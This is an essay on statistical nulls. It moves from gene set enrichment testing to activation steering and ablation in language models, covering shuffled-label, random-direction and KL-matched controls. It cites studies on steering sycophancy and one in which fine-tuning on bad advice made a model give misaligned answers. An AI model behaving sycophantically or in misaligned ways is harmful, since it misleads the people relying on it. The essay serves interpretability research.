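Filtering doesn't help when all the genes are detectable but some are easier to detect than others. This happens in RNA sequencing, which has largely replaced microarrays. RNA sequencing breaks RNA into fragments and counts how many come from each gene, so a long gene produces more fragments than a short one with the same expression. Suppose two genes both become 20% more active. If the short one goes from 100 fragments to 120, the change is about 1.3 standard errors. A gene four times as long goes from 400 to 480, which is about 2.7 standard errors and statistically significant. Sets of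 long genes therefore tend to look enriched.

Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010), in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq*, corrected for this with a method called GOseq, which has three steps:

1. Identify the differentially expressed genes with any standard method.
2. Fit a curve for the probability that a gene is on this list, given its length. The curve can only rise with length.
3. Draw many random lists of the same size, choosing genes with the probabilities from the curve, and count how many genes in each list belong to the set. The p-value is the share of random lists with at least as many as the real one.

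The random lists are then as biased towards long genes as the real list is. Young and colleagues tried this on prostate cancer cells treated with a hormone, and 8 of the 25 top-ranked categories changed. "Membrane" fell from 16th place to 702nd, while "translational elongation", whose genes are unusually short, rose from 92nd to 8th. They also compared liver and kidney samples that other researchers had measured with both RNA-seq and microarrays. GOseq's results agreed better with the microarray results, which have no length bias, but the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.067).

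It is less clear whether to match on expression. Highly expressed genes also produce more fragments and are easier to detect. When Young and colleagues corrected for the total number of fragments, more than half of the significant categories changed. But expression is partly biological, so this correction can remove some of what a researcher wants to find. They left users to choose based on the question they are studying.

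Another repair is to include gene length as a covariate in a regression, as Mi, Di and colleagues (2012) do in *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression*. Newer methods of counting fragments also reduce length bias, according to *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements*.

### Random phenotypes in place of random genes

Brain researchers encountered several of these problems at once. They use atlases that record the expression of thousands of genes in each brain region, and compare them with a phenotype, which is some other property that varies across regions, such as the density of a cell type or the number of connections. They correlate each gene's expression with the phenotype across regions, then test whether the genes in a category have higher correlations than random genes.

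Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, became suspicious because analyses of very different phenotypes kept finding the same gene categories. "Chemical synaptic transmission" had come up in 19 of the 76 analyses they surveyed. To test whether the method was responsible, they made 10,000 fake phenotypes by giving every brain region a random number, then ran the standard analysis on each one, so any significant category was a false positive.

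As a reference, they also scrambled each gene's map separately, which destroyed the correlations between genes. A category was then significant for 0.002% of the fake phenotypes on average. With the real gene maps, the average was 1.5% in mice, 875 times as high, and 1.0% in humans, 582 times as high. The ratios are so large partly because the reference rate is tiny, but the absolute rates are bad too. Even after correction for multiple tests, a map of random numbers produced about 15 significant categories per 1,000 in mice. The worst category was significant for 23% of the fake phenotypes in mice and 25% in humans.

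The main cause was again correlation within categories. If a random phenotype resembles one gene's map, it also resembles the maps of genes with similar patterns. Genes in brain-related categories have especially similar maps, so the false positives looked plausible. "Regulation of synaptic plasticity" was significant for 23% of the random mouse phenotypes and "learning" for 20%. Gene maps and most real phenotypes are also smooth, meaning that nearby regions tend to have similar values, and two smooth maps are more likely to match by chance. With smooth fake phenotypes, the average false positive rate rose to 2.8% in mice and 2.2% in humans.

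Categories with high false-positive rates appeared more often in the published literature. This suggests that some published findings are false but isn't conclusive, because brain categories might also have more real associations with brain phenotypes.

Fulcher and colleagues replaced the random genes with random phenotypes, which is the counterpart of shuffling labels. The researcher keeps the category and the gene maps, and tests whether the category matches the real phenotype better than it matches fake ones. The fake phenotypes can also be made smooth to match the real one's spatial structure. Of 14 real analyses, 9 had significant categories when tested against random genes, 1 against random phenotypes and none against smooth random phenotypes. In one analysis, which used the density of a type of support cell, the p-value for "aerobic respiration" rose from 0.0000005 to 0.01 to 0.06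 across the same three tests.

Testing against random phenotypes can also produce more discoveries than testing against random genes. For the density of inhibitory neurons, random genes gave 8 significant categories and random phenotypes gave 149. This phenotype follows a broad gradient across the cortex that many genes share, so most gene sets match it better than they match random numbers. The cancer signatures had the same problem, since nearly everything was related to proliferation. When smooth fake phenotypes were used instead, none of the 149 categories remained significant. Fulcher and colleagues also suggest shuffling regions only within large anatomical divisions, because a general difference between cortex and the rest of the brain can otherwise make a phenotype's results look specific to it.

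### Restandardisation

Years earlier, Efron and Tibshirani had combined both kinds of randomisation in a method that takes the typical score from random genes and the effect of correlations from shuffled labels.

In their breast cancer data, where 113 of 129 random sets had tested as enriched, they scored each set by the average absolute z-value of its genes. Over all genes, the absolute z-values had an average of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.82. After they shuffled the labels, the average fell to 0.82 and the standard deviation to 0.60. The shuffled scores of sets of 25 independent genes would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.60/√25 = 0.12, so an ordinary set, with a score of 1.17, is nearly three standard deviations above the shuffled average.

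Restandardisation corrects every shuffled score S* for this difference:

S** = mean + (sd / sd*) × (S* − mean*)

Here mean and sd describe the individual gene scores in the real data, and mean* and sd* describe them after shuffling. In the breast cancer data, a shuffled score of 0.82 becomes 1.17, and one of 1.00 becomes 1.42. The p-value is the share of corrected scores that exceed the set's real score. An ordinary set now falls in the middle of its null distribution, whose spread still reflects the correlations within the set.

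The spread matters most for large sets. Efron and Tibshirani measured the standard deviation of a set's average z-value in a dataset on mutations in the cancer gene p53. It was larger when they shuffled labels than when they drew random genes, by 8% for the median set and by 50% for the median set of 50 or more genes.

The corrected scores matched the 129 random sets much better, but they were somewhat too spread out. Like GSEA, restandardisation has an exact null hypothesis that is hard to state, and it needs enough subjects for shuffling to be useful. *Gene set analysis controlling for length bias in RNA-seq experiments* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2017) later added a correction for gene length to the same procedure.

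### What the benchmarks found

Comparisons of whole methods have produced different winners, largely because they used different criteria. Rahmatallah, Emmert-Streib and Glazko (2015), in *Gene set analysis approaches for RNA-seq data*, judged methods by false positives, power and robustness. They favoured self-contained tests because competitive tests had less power and were less robust when samples varied, which made their results hard to reproduce.

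Geistlinger and colleagues came closer to the opposite conclusion. They ran ten methods on 42 microarray datasets and 15 RNA sequencing datasets, mostly from cancers. After multiple-testing correction, several competitive methods, including GSEA and Efron and Tibshirani's, often returned no significant sets, while two self-contained methods often returned every set as significant. In leukaemia data with the real labels, those two methods also returned every random set of more than 50 genes as significant. With shuffled labels, all ten methods had average false-positive rates near 5%, so the self-contained methods were valid tests of their own null hypothesis.

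Geistlinger and colleagues also tested how highly each method ranked relevant sets, using a database that scores genes by their known connection to each disease. Competitive methods did clearly better. The simple over-representation test did about as well as the best method, even though it unrealistically assumes that genes are independent. A test can therefore have unreliable p-values and still rank sets usefully. The scores depend partly on how often papers mention a gene together with a disease, so this benchmark may favour methods that find well-studied genes.

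Small samples remain a problem for every approach. *Evaluating the comparative performance of popular gene set test methods* (2019) used 8,700 simulated datasets in 100 scenarios and found that no method performed well when genes had realistic correlations. With two to four samples, as is common in real experiments, the methods generally either lacked power or gave too many false discoveries.

Geistlinger and colleagues recommend reporting the share of all genes that were differentially expressed alongside any self-contained result. In their RNA sequencing datasets, that share was between 34% and 79%, high enough that a significant gene set is unsurprising.

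## Match the claim to the null

Valid tests showed that many of the breast cancer signatures were associated with survival, but this was the wrong claim to test because most random signatures were too. The same mistake is easy to make in steering, because "this vector controls sycophancy" can mean several things, and each needs a different comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of statistical practice in the field, calls this a mismatch between estimand and claim, meaning that researchers measure a different quantity from the one their claim is about.

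### From a sentence to a null

A researcher can avoid the mismatch in three steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that names the effect, its sign and what it depends on.
2. Suppose that the sentence is false but the effect appeared anyway, and write down what could have produced it.
3. Choose null directions that share whatever step 2 named and lack what the claim names.

One could claim that subtracting the vector from the 2023 sycophancy post raised the TruthfulQA score because the vector captures the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. If that is false, the score rose for some reason unrelated to which answers were sycophantic, such as the wording of the questions or the way the vector was averaged. The right null directions for this claim are vectors built the same way from the same answers but with random labels, because they share those other possible causes.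 If the claim is instead that subtracting the vector raised the score more than a push in an arbitrary direction would have, the labels don't matter, and the null directions should be arbitrary.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a similar standard. The control should match the target on everything that could produce the effect by itself, as far as its construction allows, and carry no information about the variable in the claim. The researcher should then check and report whatever the construction failed to match.

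In one of Eftekharizadeh's experiments, two kinds of null direction led to opposite conclusions about the same target. Models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had picked a certain wrong option, then explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that recovered which option the expert had named, edited the activations along them, and measured how far the model's predictions moved at the start of the explanation. In the model with the largest effect, these directions had a clearly larger effect than random directions with the same covariance as the activations. But directions fitted by the same procedure to scrambled option labels had 61% to 76% of the effect. So there was good evidence that the fitted directions do more than typical directions, but not that the effect depends on which option the expert named.

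### Five claims

The table lists five claims researchers make about a target direction v. A "false positive" in the last column is a result that is correct for its row's comparison but that a reader could mistake for evidence about v's feature.

| Claim | Comparator | Unit sampled | Gene set counterpart | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v changes the behaviour at all | Unsteered model | Prompts | Self-contained test across subjects | Almost any hard push |
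| The labels matter | Shuffled-label null | Example pairs | Shuffling the subjects' group labels | A second concept that goes with the labels |
| v beats directions unrelated to the data | Isotropic null | Directions in the whole space | Random genes from a database, active or not | An ordinary direction among those the model uses |
| v beats other directions the model uses | In-subspace null | Directions in the activation subspace | Random genes active in the experiment | A meaningful direction for some other concept |
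| v beats features of similar activity | Matched-statistic null | Features with the same firing rate | Random genes of similar length | A feature that differs on something unmatched |

The unsteered model is the right comparator for the claim that v changes the behaviour at all, but not for stronger claims. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), for example, steered the model OLMo towards and away from social events in stories. A random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering, and by 7.8 points at double the strength.

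At the lower of those strengths, steering away from social events reduced their share by 17.8 points more than the random direction did. The reduction was about 24 points compared with the unsteered model, so the random direction alone produced roughly a quarter of it. Steering towards social events raised their share by 23.7 points relative to the random direction but by only about 17 relative to no steering. Both effects were real, but using the unsteered model as the baseline exaggerated the first and understated the second.

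The "unit sampled" column shows what a result can generalise to. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* used 100 random seeds but only one random direction, so its confidence intervals cover variation across seeds but not across random directions, a limitation stated in the paper. A researcher who claims that v beats arbitrary directions in general needs to test many of them.

In gene set testing, the sampling unit and the null hypothesis usually go together. Ackermann and Strimmer (2009), in *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis*, compared 261 variants of gene set tests and treated most of their components as interchangeable, except for the null hypothesis and the sampling scheme, which depend on each other. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (2022) adds that researchers can modify competitive methods to make them self-contained. The same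 switch is worth checking for in steering papers, where replacing random directions with shuffled labels also changes the claim.

The researcher specifies the sign of the effect in the first step of the procedure because positive and negative effects can cancel, making null directions appear to have little effect. Ackermann and Strimmer simulated sets of 20 genes in which ten became more active and ten less active. Tests based on the average of the signed statistics never detected these sets, but squaring the statistics first raised the detection rate to about 86%. Similarly, some null directions can raise a score while others lower it, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that each direction has little effect. The researcher should compare signed effects if the claim is that v raises the score, and absolute effects if the claim is only that v matters.

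### A toy model

A small linear model shows how far apart two reasonable-looking nulls can be. Let s be a score for the behaviour and g its gradient, the vector that points in the direction in which s rises fastest. Adding cv to the activations then changes the score by

Δs = c (v · g) = c ‖g‖ cos(v, g)

If every direction has length 1 and is scaled by the same coefficient c, each direction's effect is proportional to the cosine of its angle with g, so comparing the effects of two directions only compares how closely they align with g.

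Suppose the activation space has 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 2 7B, but the activations vary in only 16 of them. Both g and the target direction v lie within those 16, and the cosine between them is 0.25.

A direction drawn uniformly from a k-dimensional space containing g gives a baseline for judging whether 0.25 is large. Its squared cosines with any k perpendicular axes add up to 1. We can choose g as one of the axes, and a uniform draw favors none of them, so the average squared cosine with g is 1/k. Because the average cosine is zero, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√k.

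For isotropic null directions, k is 4,096 and the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The target is 16 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability that a random direction does at least as well is around 10⁻⁵⁹. For in-subspace null directions, k is 16 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The target is then one standard deviation from the mean, and about one in six random directions from the subspace would do at least as well (p ≈ 0.17), so v is not unusual among them.

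The gap arises because an isotropic direction has, on average, only 16/4,096 of its squared length inside the subspace, or about a sixteenth of its length. The part outside the subspace doesn't affect the score. Beating isotropic directions mainly shows that v lies in the part of the space that affects the behaviour. The researcher may have known this already, since v came from the model's own activations.

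In this model, a cosine of 0.026 with g is enough to pass a one-sided test against isotropic directions at the 5% level. About 46% of arbitrary in-subspace directions have a cosine at least that large, close to the maximum of 50%, since half of them point away from g. If the researcher ignores the sign, about 91% pass. To pass the same one-sided test against in-subspace directions, v would need a cosine of about 0.41.

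The result also depends on how many dimensions the researcher includes in the activation subspace. The table shows results for the same v and g, with null directions drawn from larger and larger subspaces that contain the original 16 dimensions.

| Dimensions in the null | Standard deviation of the cosine | Distance of v, in standard deviations | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 |
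| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 0.063 | 4 | 0.00003 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 16 | 10⁻⁵⁹ |

The extra dimensions don't affect the score, but adding them makes v look better without changing v. A researcher saw the same effect after adding inactive genes to the background of an over-representation test.

The in-subspace comparison is this demanding only if g lies in the subspace. Part of g might lie outside it, because a behaviour could depend on dimensions in which the activations vary little. If only a quarter of g's squared length were inside the 16 dimensions, in-subspace directions would have half the effect on average, and the p-value for a target with the same cosine of 0.25 would fall from 0.17 to about 0.02.

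Real models are not linear either, at least not at the strengths researchers use. In a linear model, the effects of v and −v cancel, so isotropic directions should have an average effect of zero. When Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B, their isotropic directions had an average effect about a quarter as large as the target's. The toy model helps explain why the two nulls disagree, but its 16 standard deviations are not a prediction for any real model.

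### Both outcomes in real models

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors and found a target that beat a random direction but not other directions from the model, and another that beat both. To build a function vector, a researcher takes prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translation, and averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for it. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

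They then gave the model examples with the outputs swapped, so that "dog" might be followed by the Spanish for "cat", and tested whether adding the function vector restored the right answer. A score of 1 means that adding the direction improved the result as much as replacing the final token's activations, at the chosen layer and every later one, with activations from a prompt with correct examples. Every comparison direction had the same length as the function vector.

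| Direction added | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Random direction | between −0.32 and 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Three directions derived from the model's activations | between −0.32 and 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

Both function vectors look specific when compared only with the random direction. Llama's still looks specific when compared with the other three directions, but in Qwen all three do at least as well as the target.

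The three comparison directions don't count equally against the Qwen vector. Two came from the difference between correct and swapped examples of the same task, one computed for each individual prompt and one averaged over other prompts. Both contain information about the past tense, so we would expect them to help. The third was a function vector for a different task. Its score of at least 0.61 counts most against the Qwen vector, because it means the effect doesn't depend on having the vector for the right task. A comparison direction is a null direction only if it lacks what the claim is about, so the first two are not null directions for a claim about the task.

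Shih and colleagues also tested whether a function vector works by recreating the activation the model has when it performs the task normally. A null direction wouldn't help test this claim. If it were true, inserting the normal activation at the same layer should also work, but doing so produced less than 2% of the reference improvement in either model. The function vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between the normal and swapped activations, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to that size. So although Llama's vector was specific among the directions tested, it probably didn't work by restoring the model's usual state.

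### Using several nulls

Researchers can compare a target with several kinds of null direction, as Raj did with three. A stricter policy is to accept the target only if it beats all of them. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which studies neural networks trained on gene data, calls the choice of null one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest check required the real result to exceed the 95th percentile of every null distribution.

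Requiring a vector to beat every null prevents researchers from picking whichever null gives the best result, but it also combines several claims into one, so a failure is hard to interpret. The sycophancy vector of Luo and colleagues had a larger average effect than every isotropic and in-subspace direction, but it narrowly failed against shuffled-label directions. Saying only that it "failed the audit" would be accurate but not very useful, so they report each comparison separately, which seems better.

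The nulls have no fixed order from weak to strict, so passing the one that seems strictest isn't enough. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the target beat directions with realistic geometry but failed against directions built from scrambled labels. The toy model can produce the reverse if the example pairs differ mostly in topic and topic has no effect on the score. Vectors built from shuffled labels will then consist mostly of topic differences and have almost no effect, so v will beat nearly all of them, but one in six in-subspace directions will still beat v. The labels matter in that case, but v is no better than many other directions the model uses.

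When a target fails its control, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion "not established", because a different layer or a different kind of edit might have revealed the effect. One reason to write down the claim before running the comparisons is that, with five claims available, a researcher who waits for the results can usually find one that fits them.

### Where the analogy with gene sets fails

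The gene set column is an analogy that steering researchers do not seem to have drawn themselves. Luo and colleagues distinguish their nulls by what each one preserves, much as statisticians did for gene sets, but they do not refer to that literature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws its analogy from neuroscience. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scans of a dead salmon. Most of the nulls it recommends are altered networks, such as one with random weights, and it notes that different nulls answer different questions.

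*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* calls an SAE feature "enriched" for a token if that token follows the feature's activations more than four times as often as usual. All 16 of its artificial null features, including random directions and scrambled features, failed this test. That result supports the claim that an enriched feature is associated with its token, but not that the model uses the feature to predict the token. Fewer than half of the enriched features passed the ablation test for that second claim.

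The analogy is weakest for the competitive claims, because directions form a continuum, whereas genes come in a finite list. "A random gene" has an obvious meaning once the researcher has settled on the list, but "a random direction" is undefined until they choose a distribution. Even a uniform draw depends on how the dimensions are scaled, because rescaling them so that the activations vary equally in each changes which directions the draw favours. A null direction can also partly overlap with the target, whereas a gene is either in the set or outside it, so researchers need to report retained alignment. SAE features do form a finite list, so matched-feature comparisons are closer to gene set testing, although a different SAE would give a different list.

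Steering is also an intervention, whereas most gene expression studies are observational. The researcher chooses how strongly to steer, and nearly every direction will change the output if the vector is scaled up enough, so there is no natural equivalent of the proportion of genes that are differentially expressed. The advantage of intervening is that a steering experiment shows that adding the vector caused the change, whereas the signatures were only correlated with survival, often through proliferation. It remains uncertain which property of the vector was responsible.

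Some objections to gene sampling are weaker for directions. Goeman and Bühlmann pointed out that biologists don't draw genes at random, but steering researchers do draw null directions that way. They can also draw more of them and make the draws independent, so the inflated false-positive rates that correlated genes produced don't apply here. The target direction, however, came from data and often from a search over layers, so researchers still have to argue that it is exchangeable with the null directions.

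Much of gene set testing also involves combining evidence from many genes, but a single target direction is more like a set with one member. Goeman and Bühlmann considered such sets awkward for competitive tests because the result can differ so much from the ordinary test of the same gene. For a direction, that difference is the purpose of the comparison, because the researcher already knows that v has an effect and wants to know whether that effect is unusual. Set size matters again when researchers ablate many directions at once, as in the BERT experiments that removed 738, and the control then has to remove the same number.

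Venet and colleagues used signatures that may be a better counterpart than gene sets in general. They scored each patient on a signature's first principal component, the weighted sum of its genes that varies most between patients. This sum is a direction in gene expression space, so their random signatures were in effect null directions restricted to a fixed number of genes.

A gene expression study usually has one sample of subjects, who supply both the labels and the measurements. A steering study has two samples: the example pairs used to build the vector and the prompts used to test it. Shuffling the example pairs' labels shows how much the result depends on those labels. It doesn't change the test prompts, so it can't show whether the result would hold on new prompts.

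## Give every direction the same dose

If a researcher pushes harder with the target than with the null directions, the comparison partly measures that difference in strength. Suppose the researcher in the toy model doubles the target's coefficient but not the coefficient of the null directions drawn from the 16-dimensional subspace. A null direction then needs a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient, instead of 0.25, to match the target's effect. The p-value falls from 0.17 to 0.02, even though the target's direction hasn't changed.

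Every direction needs the same dose. For steering, researchers can equalise either the length of the added vector or its effect on unrelated predictions. Ablation has no coefficient to adjust, so it needs a different method.

### Equal norm

The simplest method is to scale every direction to the same length and use the same coefficient. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, did this with random unit vectors. Abstention showed no clear trend as the coefficient on the random vectors grew, and the paper concludes that the target direction's effect came from its orientation, not the size of the perturbation. That is right if "size" means length, but a random vector of equal length may disturb the model much less than the target does.

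A vector's length is a poor measure of its dose because later layers are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), Gao, Peng and colleagues built CAA vectors from questions about social norms with options A, B and C. When they assigned the letters to different answers, much of the steering effect still followed the letters. The part of each vector along the directions that most influenced the choice of letter had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of this effect. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), removing 5% of a steering direction's length reduced its effect by 59%.

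The same length also means different things for different activations. A vector of length 10, added at right angles to an activation of length 100, rotates it by about 6 degrees. It rotates an activation of length 20 by about 27 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that activation lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma. Raj therefore reports strength relative to the residual stream:

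η = |c| ‖v‖ / r

where r is the average length of the activations at that layer. A larger η went with greater damage to the prediction of ordinary text (a rank correlation of 0.82). This makes η useful for comparing layers and models, but it doesn't make null directions any fairer. Within one layer of one model, r is the same for every direction, so equal η is just equal norm.

### Equal off-target KL

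The alternative is to match directions by KL divergence, the usual measure of how much a model's predictions change. If the model gives token i a probability pᵢ before steering and qᵢ after it, then

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

which is zero if steering changes nothing. Averaging it over unrelated prompts gives the off-target KL.

For small pushes, a short derivation links KL to the coefficient. A model computes a score called a logit for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If steering adds δᵢ to the logit of token i, the new probability qᵢ is pᵢ exp(δᵢ), divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. Substituting this into the definition gives

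KL = log Σ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σ pᵢδᵢ

For small δ, the first term is approximately the mean of δ plus half its variance, with both weighted by the probabilities p. The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ Var(δ)

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this interpretation for steering just before the logits. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and steering raises one logit by 0.2. The variance of the logit changes is 0.01, so the KL is about 0.005. If steering raises both logits by 0.2, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same, regardless of the steering vector's length.

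To first order, adding cv to the activations changes the logits by cJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. The variance is then c² times a number that depends only on the direction:

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

F is the Fisher information matrix, and vᵀFv measures the model's sensitivity to v. For off-target KL, F is an average over the unrelated prompts. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula for intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. It also reports that GPT-2 Small's sensitivity fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, ranked from highest to lowest sensitivity. For the same KL, c is proportional to 1/√(vᵀFv), so if the model is a million times less sensitive to a direction, that direction needs a coefficient 1,000 times as large.

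The formula also predicts what happens to the behaviour score s. To first order, steering changes s by c(v · ∇s), where ∇s is the gradient that the toy model called g. If every direction must have the same off-target KL, written κ, then c = √(2κ/vᵀFv), and the effect is

Δs ≈ √(2κ) (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

as Luo and colleagues show. Directions then compete on how much they change the behaviour for a given amount of disturbance elsewhere.

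Suppose the target has vᵀFv = 4 and v · ∇s = 2, while a null direction has vᵀFv = 0.25 and v · ∇s = 0.5. The researcher sets κ to 0.1.

| | Target | Null, equal norm | Null, equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient c | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Off-target KL | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| Change in s | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

At equal norms, the target direction appears four times as effective as the null direction, but the null direction produces only a sixteenth of the target's KL. With four times the coefficient, the null direction produces the same KL and the same effect as the target.

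Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that the choice between norm matching and KL matching matters in real models. They edited a few SAE features so that a model would switch between "is" and "are". They then built a second version of each edit from the same features, with strengths estimated differently, and rescaled it to match the first by norm or by KL. On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the two versions' effects differed by an average of 0.181 logits after norm matching and 0.021 after KL matching. The original edits had switched the answer on 175 inputs. The rescaled edits failed to switch it on 11 of those inputs after norm matching and on none after KL matching.

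KL matching did not always come closer. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the norm separately at each token worked best, with an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching. On these inputs, the two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, but their norms were distributed differently across tokens.

### Searching for the coefficient

Zhang and colleagues calculated KL on the same inputs they used to measure the effect, so they treat the matching as a diagnostic. A test against null directions needs separate prompts for calculating KL. Otherwise, the KL includes the change in behaviour under test, and matching it can partly equalise the effects the researcher wants to compare.

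Luo and colleagues therefore search for each coefficient using neutral prompts only. The researcher fixes the prompts, the desired KL and the token horizon (the number of tokens over which to measure KL). For each direction, including the target, the researcher finds one coefficient that gives too little KL and another that gives too much, then narrows the range between them. If c = 1 gives 0.02 and c = 3 gives 0.18, the next value to try for a KL of 0.1 under the quadratic approximation is √5, or about 2.24. If that gives 0.12, the right coefficient lies between 1 and 2.24. The researcher measures KL directly for each coefficient tried, so the final choice doesn't depend on the approximation.

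Luo and colleagues accept any KL from 0.09 to 0.11. Within that range, coefficients for the same direction can differ by about 11%, and so can effects that are proportional to the coefficient. If the target's effect exceeds those of its nulls by less than that, their KLs need to be matched more closely.

Some directions never reach the desired KL. Raj accepted random directions within 10% of the target's KL and matched 94.7% of them overall, but only 82% in Mistral. The unmatched directions may differ systematically from the rest, perhaps because the model is unusually insensitive to them, so researchers should report how many they lost. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) instead sets the coefficient from an upper bound on KL, which limits the disturbance but doesn't give every direction the same dose.

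The match also depends on the neutral prompts. In the two-token example, a change of 0.2 in one logit gave a KL of 0.005 when both tokens had a probability of 0.5. If one token has a probability of 0.99, the same change gives about 0.0002. Prompts with obvious next words therefore make most directions look harmless and allow much larger coefficients. If the prompts are too close to the behaviour, the target's intended effect counts as disturbance, so the target gets a smaller coefficient than it should.

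The token horizon matters because steering changes the words a model writes, which then change its later predictions. Measuring KL at a single token misses this. Two studies that matched off-target KL measured different quantities: Luo and colleagues used a horizon of 16 tokens, while Raj measured only the next token at the answer position, on 48 prompts about the six other behaviours.

Equal KL at one strength doesn't guarantee a fair comparison at another. Luo and colleagues found that the quadratic law held in all 12 of their fits, but the effect on behaviour was not proportional to √κ, as the effect formula predicts. To make a claim about a range of strengths, researchers have to repeat the comparison across that range.

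### Reusing the target's coefficient

Many studies tune a coefficient for the target and then reuse it for the null directions, as Raj did in a norm-matched test. For each target direction, Raj considered only coefficients that kept losses on three capability benchmarks within a limit, picked the one with the largest behavioural gain, and applied it to 20 random directions. That coefficient suited the target, but a random direction might have had its largest effect at a different one. The random directions may also have received a smaller dose, as in the worked example.

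In Raj's test, the CAA vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its random directions at 105 of the 109 operating points with the reused coefficient, but at only 92 with KL matching. The number fell in all four models, including from 30 of 30 to 24 in Mistral. The random directions' average effect stayed near zero under both methods, probably because matching made both positive and negative effects larger. The main conclusion still held, but the norm-matched test had made the CAA vector look more exceptional than it was.

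KL matching doesn't remove the target direction's selection advantage, because the KL to match still comes from the target's best operating point. To remove it, the researcher would have to run the same coefficient search for every null direction and compare the best results. This takes a lot of compute, but it can be worth doing when the target only narrowly outperforms the null directions.

### Equal amount removed in ablation

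Ablation subtracts (h·v)v from each activation, so the squared length it removes at a token is (h·v)². The average over tokens is the second moment of h·v:

E[(h·v)²] = Var(h·v) + (mean of h·v)²

The amount that ablation removes depends on how far the activations extend along v, including any constant offset, so giving v a length of 1 does not equalise it across directions. If h·v takes the values 9, 10 and 11 equally often, its variance is only 0.67, but ablation removes an average squared length of 100.67. Replacing h·v with its mean instead of zero would remove only 0.67.

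A random unit direction in a space of d dimensions captures on average 1/d of the activations' squared length. Suppose d and the average squared length are both 5,120. Ablating a random direction then removes about 1 from the squared length, while ablating a target direction that carries 3% of it removes about 154. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), directions learned from annotated scores accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in five sets of representations. Random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%, and none of the 500 drawn for each set accounted for as much as the learned one.

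Unequal doses weaken a common control, which is to remove a random subspace with as many dimensions as the one being tested. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a model on narrow bad advice, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a "persona" subspace from the activations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the random subspace would normally contain very little of the activations, and Nadaf acknowledges that the control wasn't matched on how much it removed. The result therefore doesn't show whether misalignment fell because the persona subspace in particular was removed or because so much of the activations was removed.

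*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checked that its random ablation had an effect. Ablating the target direction cut a failure called derailing from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction gave counts of 19 and 23, but changed the wording of 42 and 44 responses. These changes show that the random ablation did something, but its dose could still have been much smaller than the target's, because a tiny edit can change one word and then everything after it.

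Choosing null directions whose second moment is already similar to the target's is better than scaling up a random ablation. Removing λ(h·v)v instead of (h·v)v multiplies the squared length removed by λ², so the random direction in the example would need λ = 12.4 to match the target. This would reverse the activation's component along v and make it 11.4 times as large, which is no longer ablation. Removing 154 random directions would match the squared length removed on average, but not the number of dimensions removed.

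For SAE features, the amount removed is easier to control. Subtracting a feature with strength a and a direction of length 1 removes a vector of squared length a² at each token. If two features are each active on 1% of tokens, with strengths of 10 and 2, the squared length removed averages 1 and 0.04 across all tokens, so matching activation frequency alone isn't enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* initially matched only activation frequency and later matched mean activation too. For sets of features, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until the length of the removed vector is within a tolerance of the target's.

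Equal removal has the same weakness as equal norm, since the model may be more sensitive to one direction than another. Ablation is steering with a coefficient of −(h·v) that varies by token, so for small edits

KL ≈ ½ E[(h·v)² vᵀFv]

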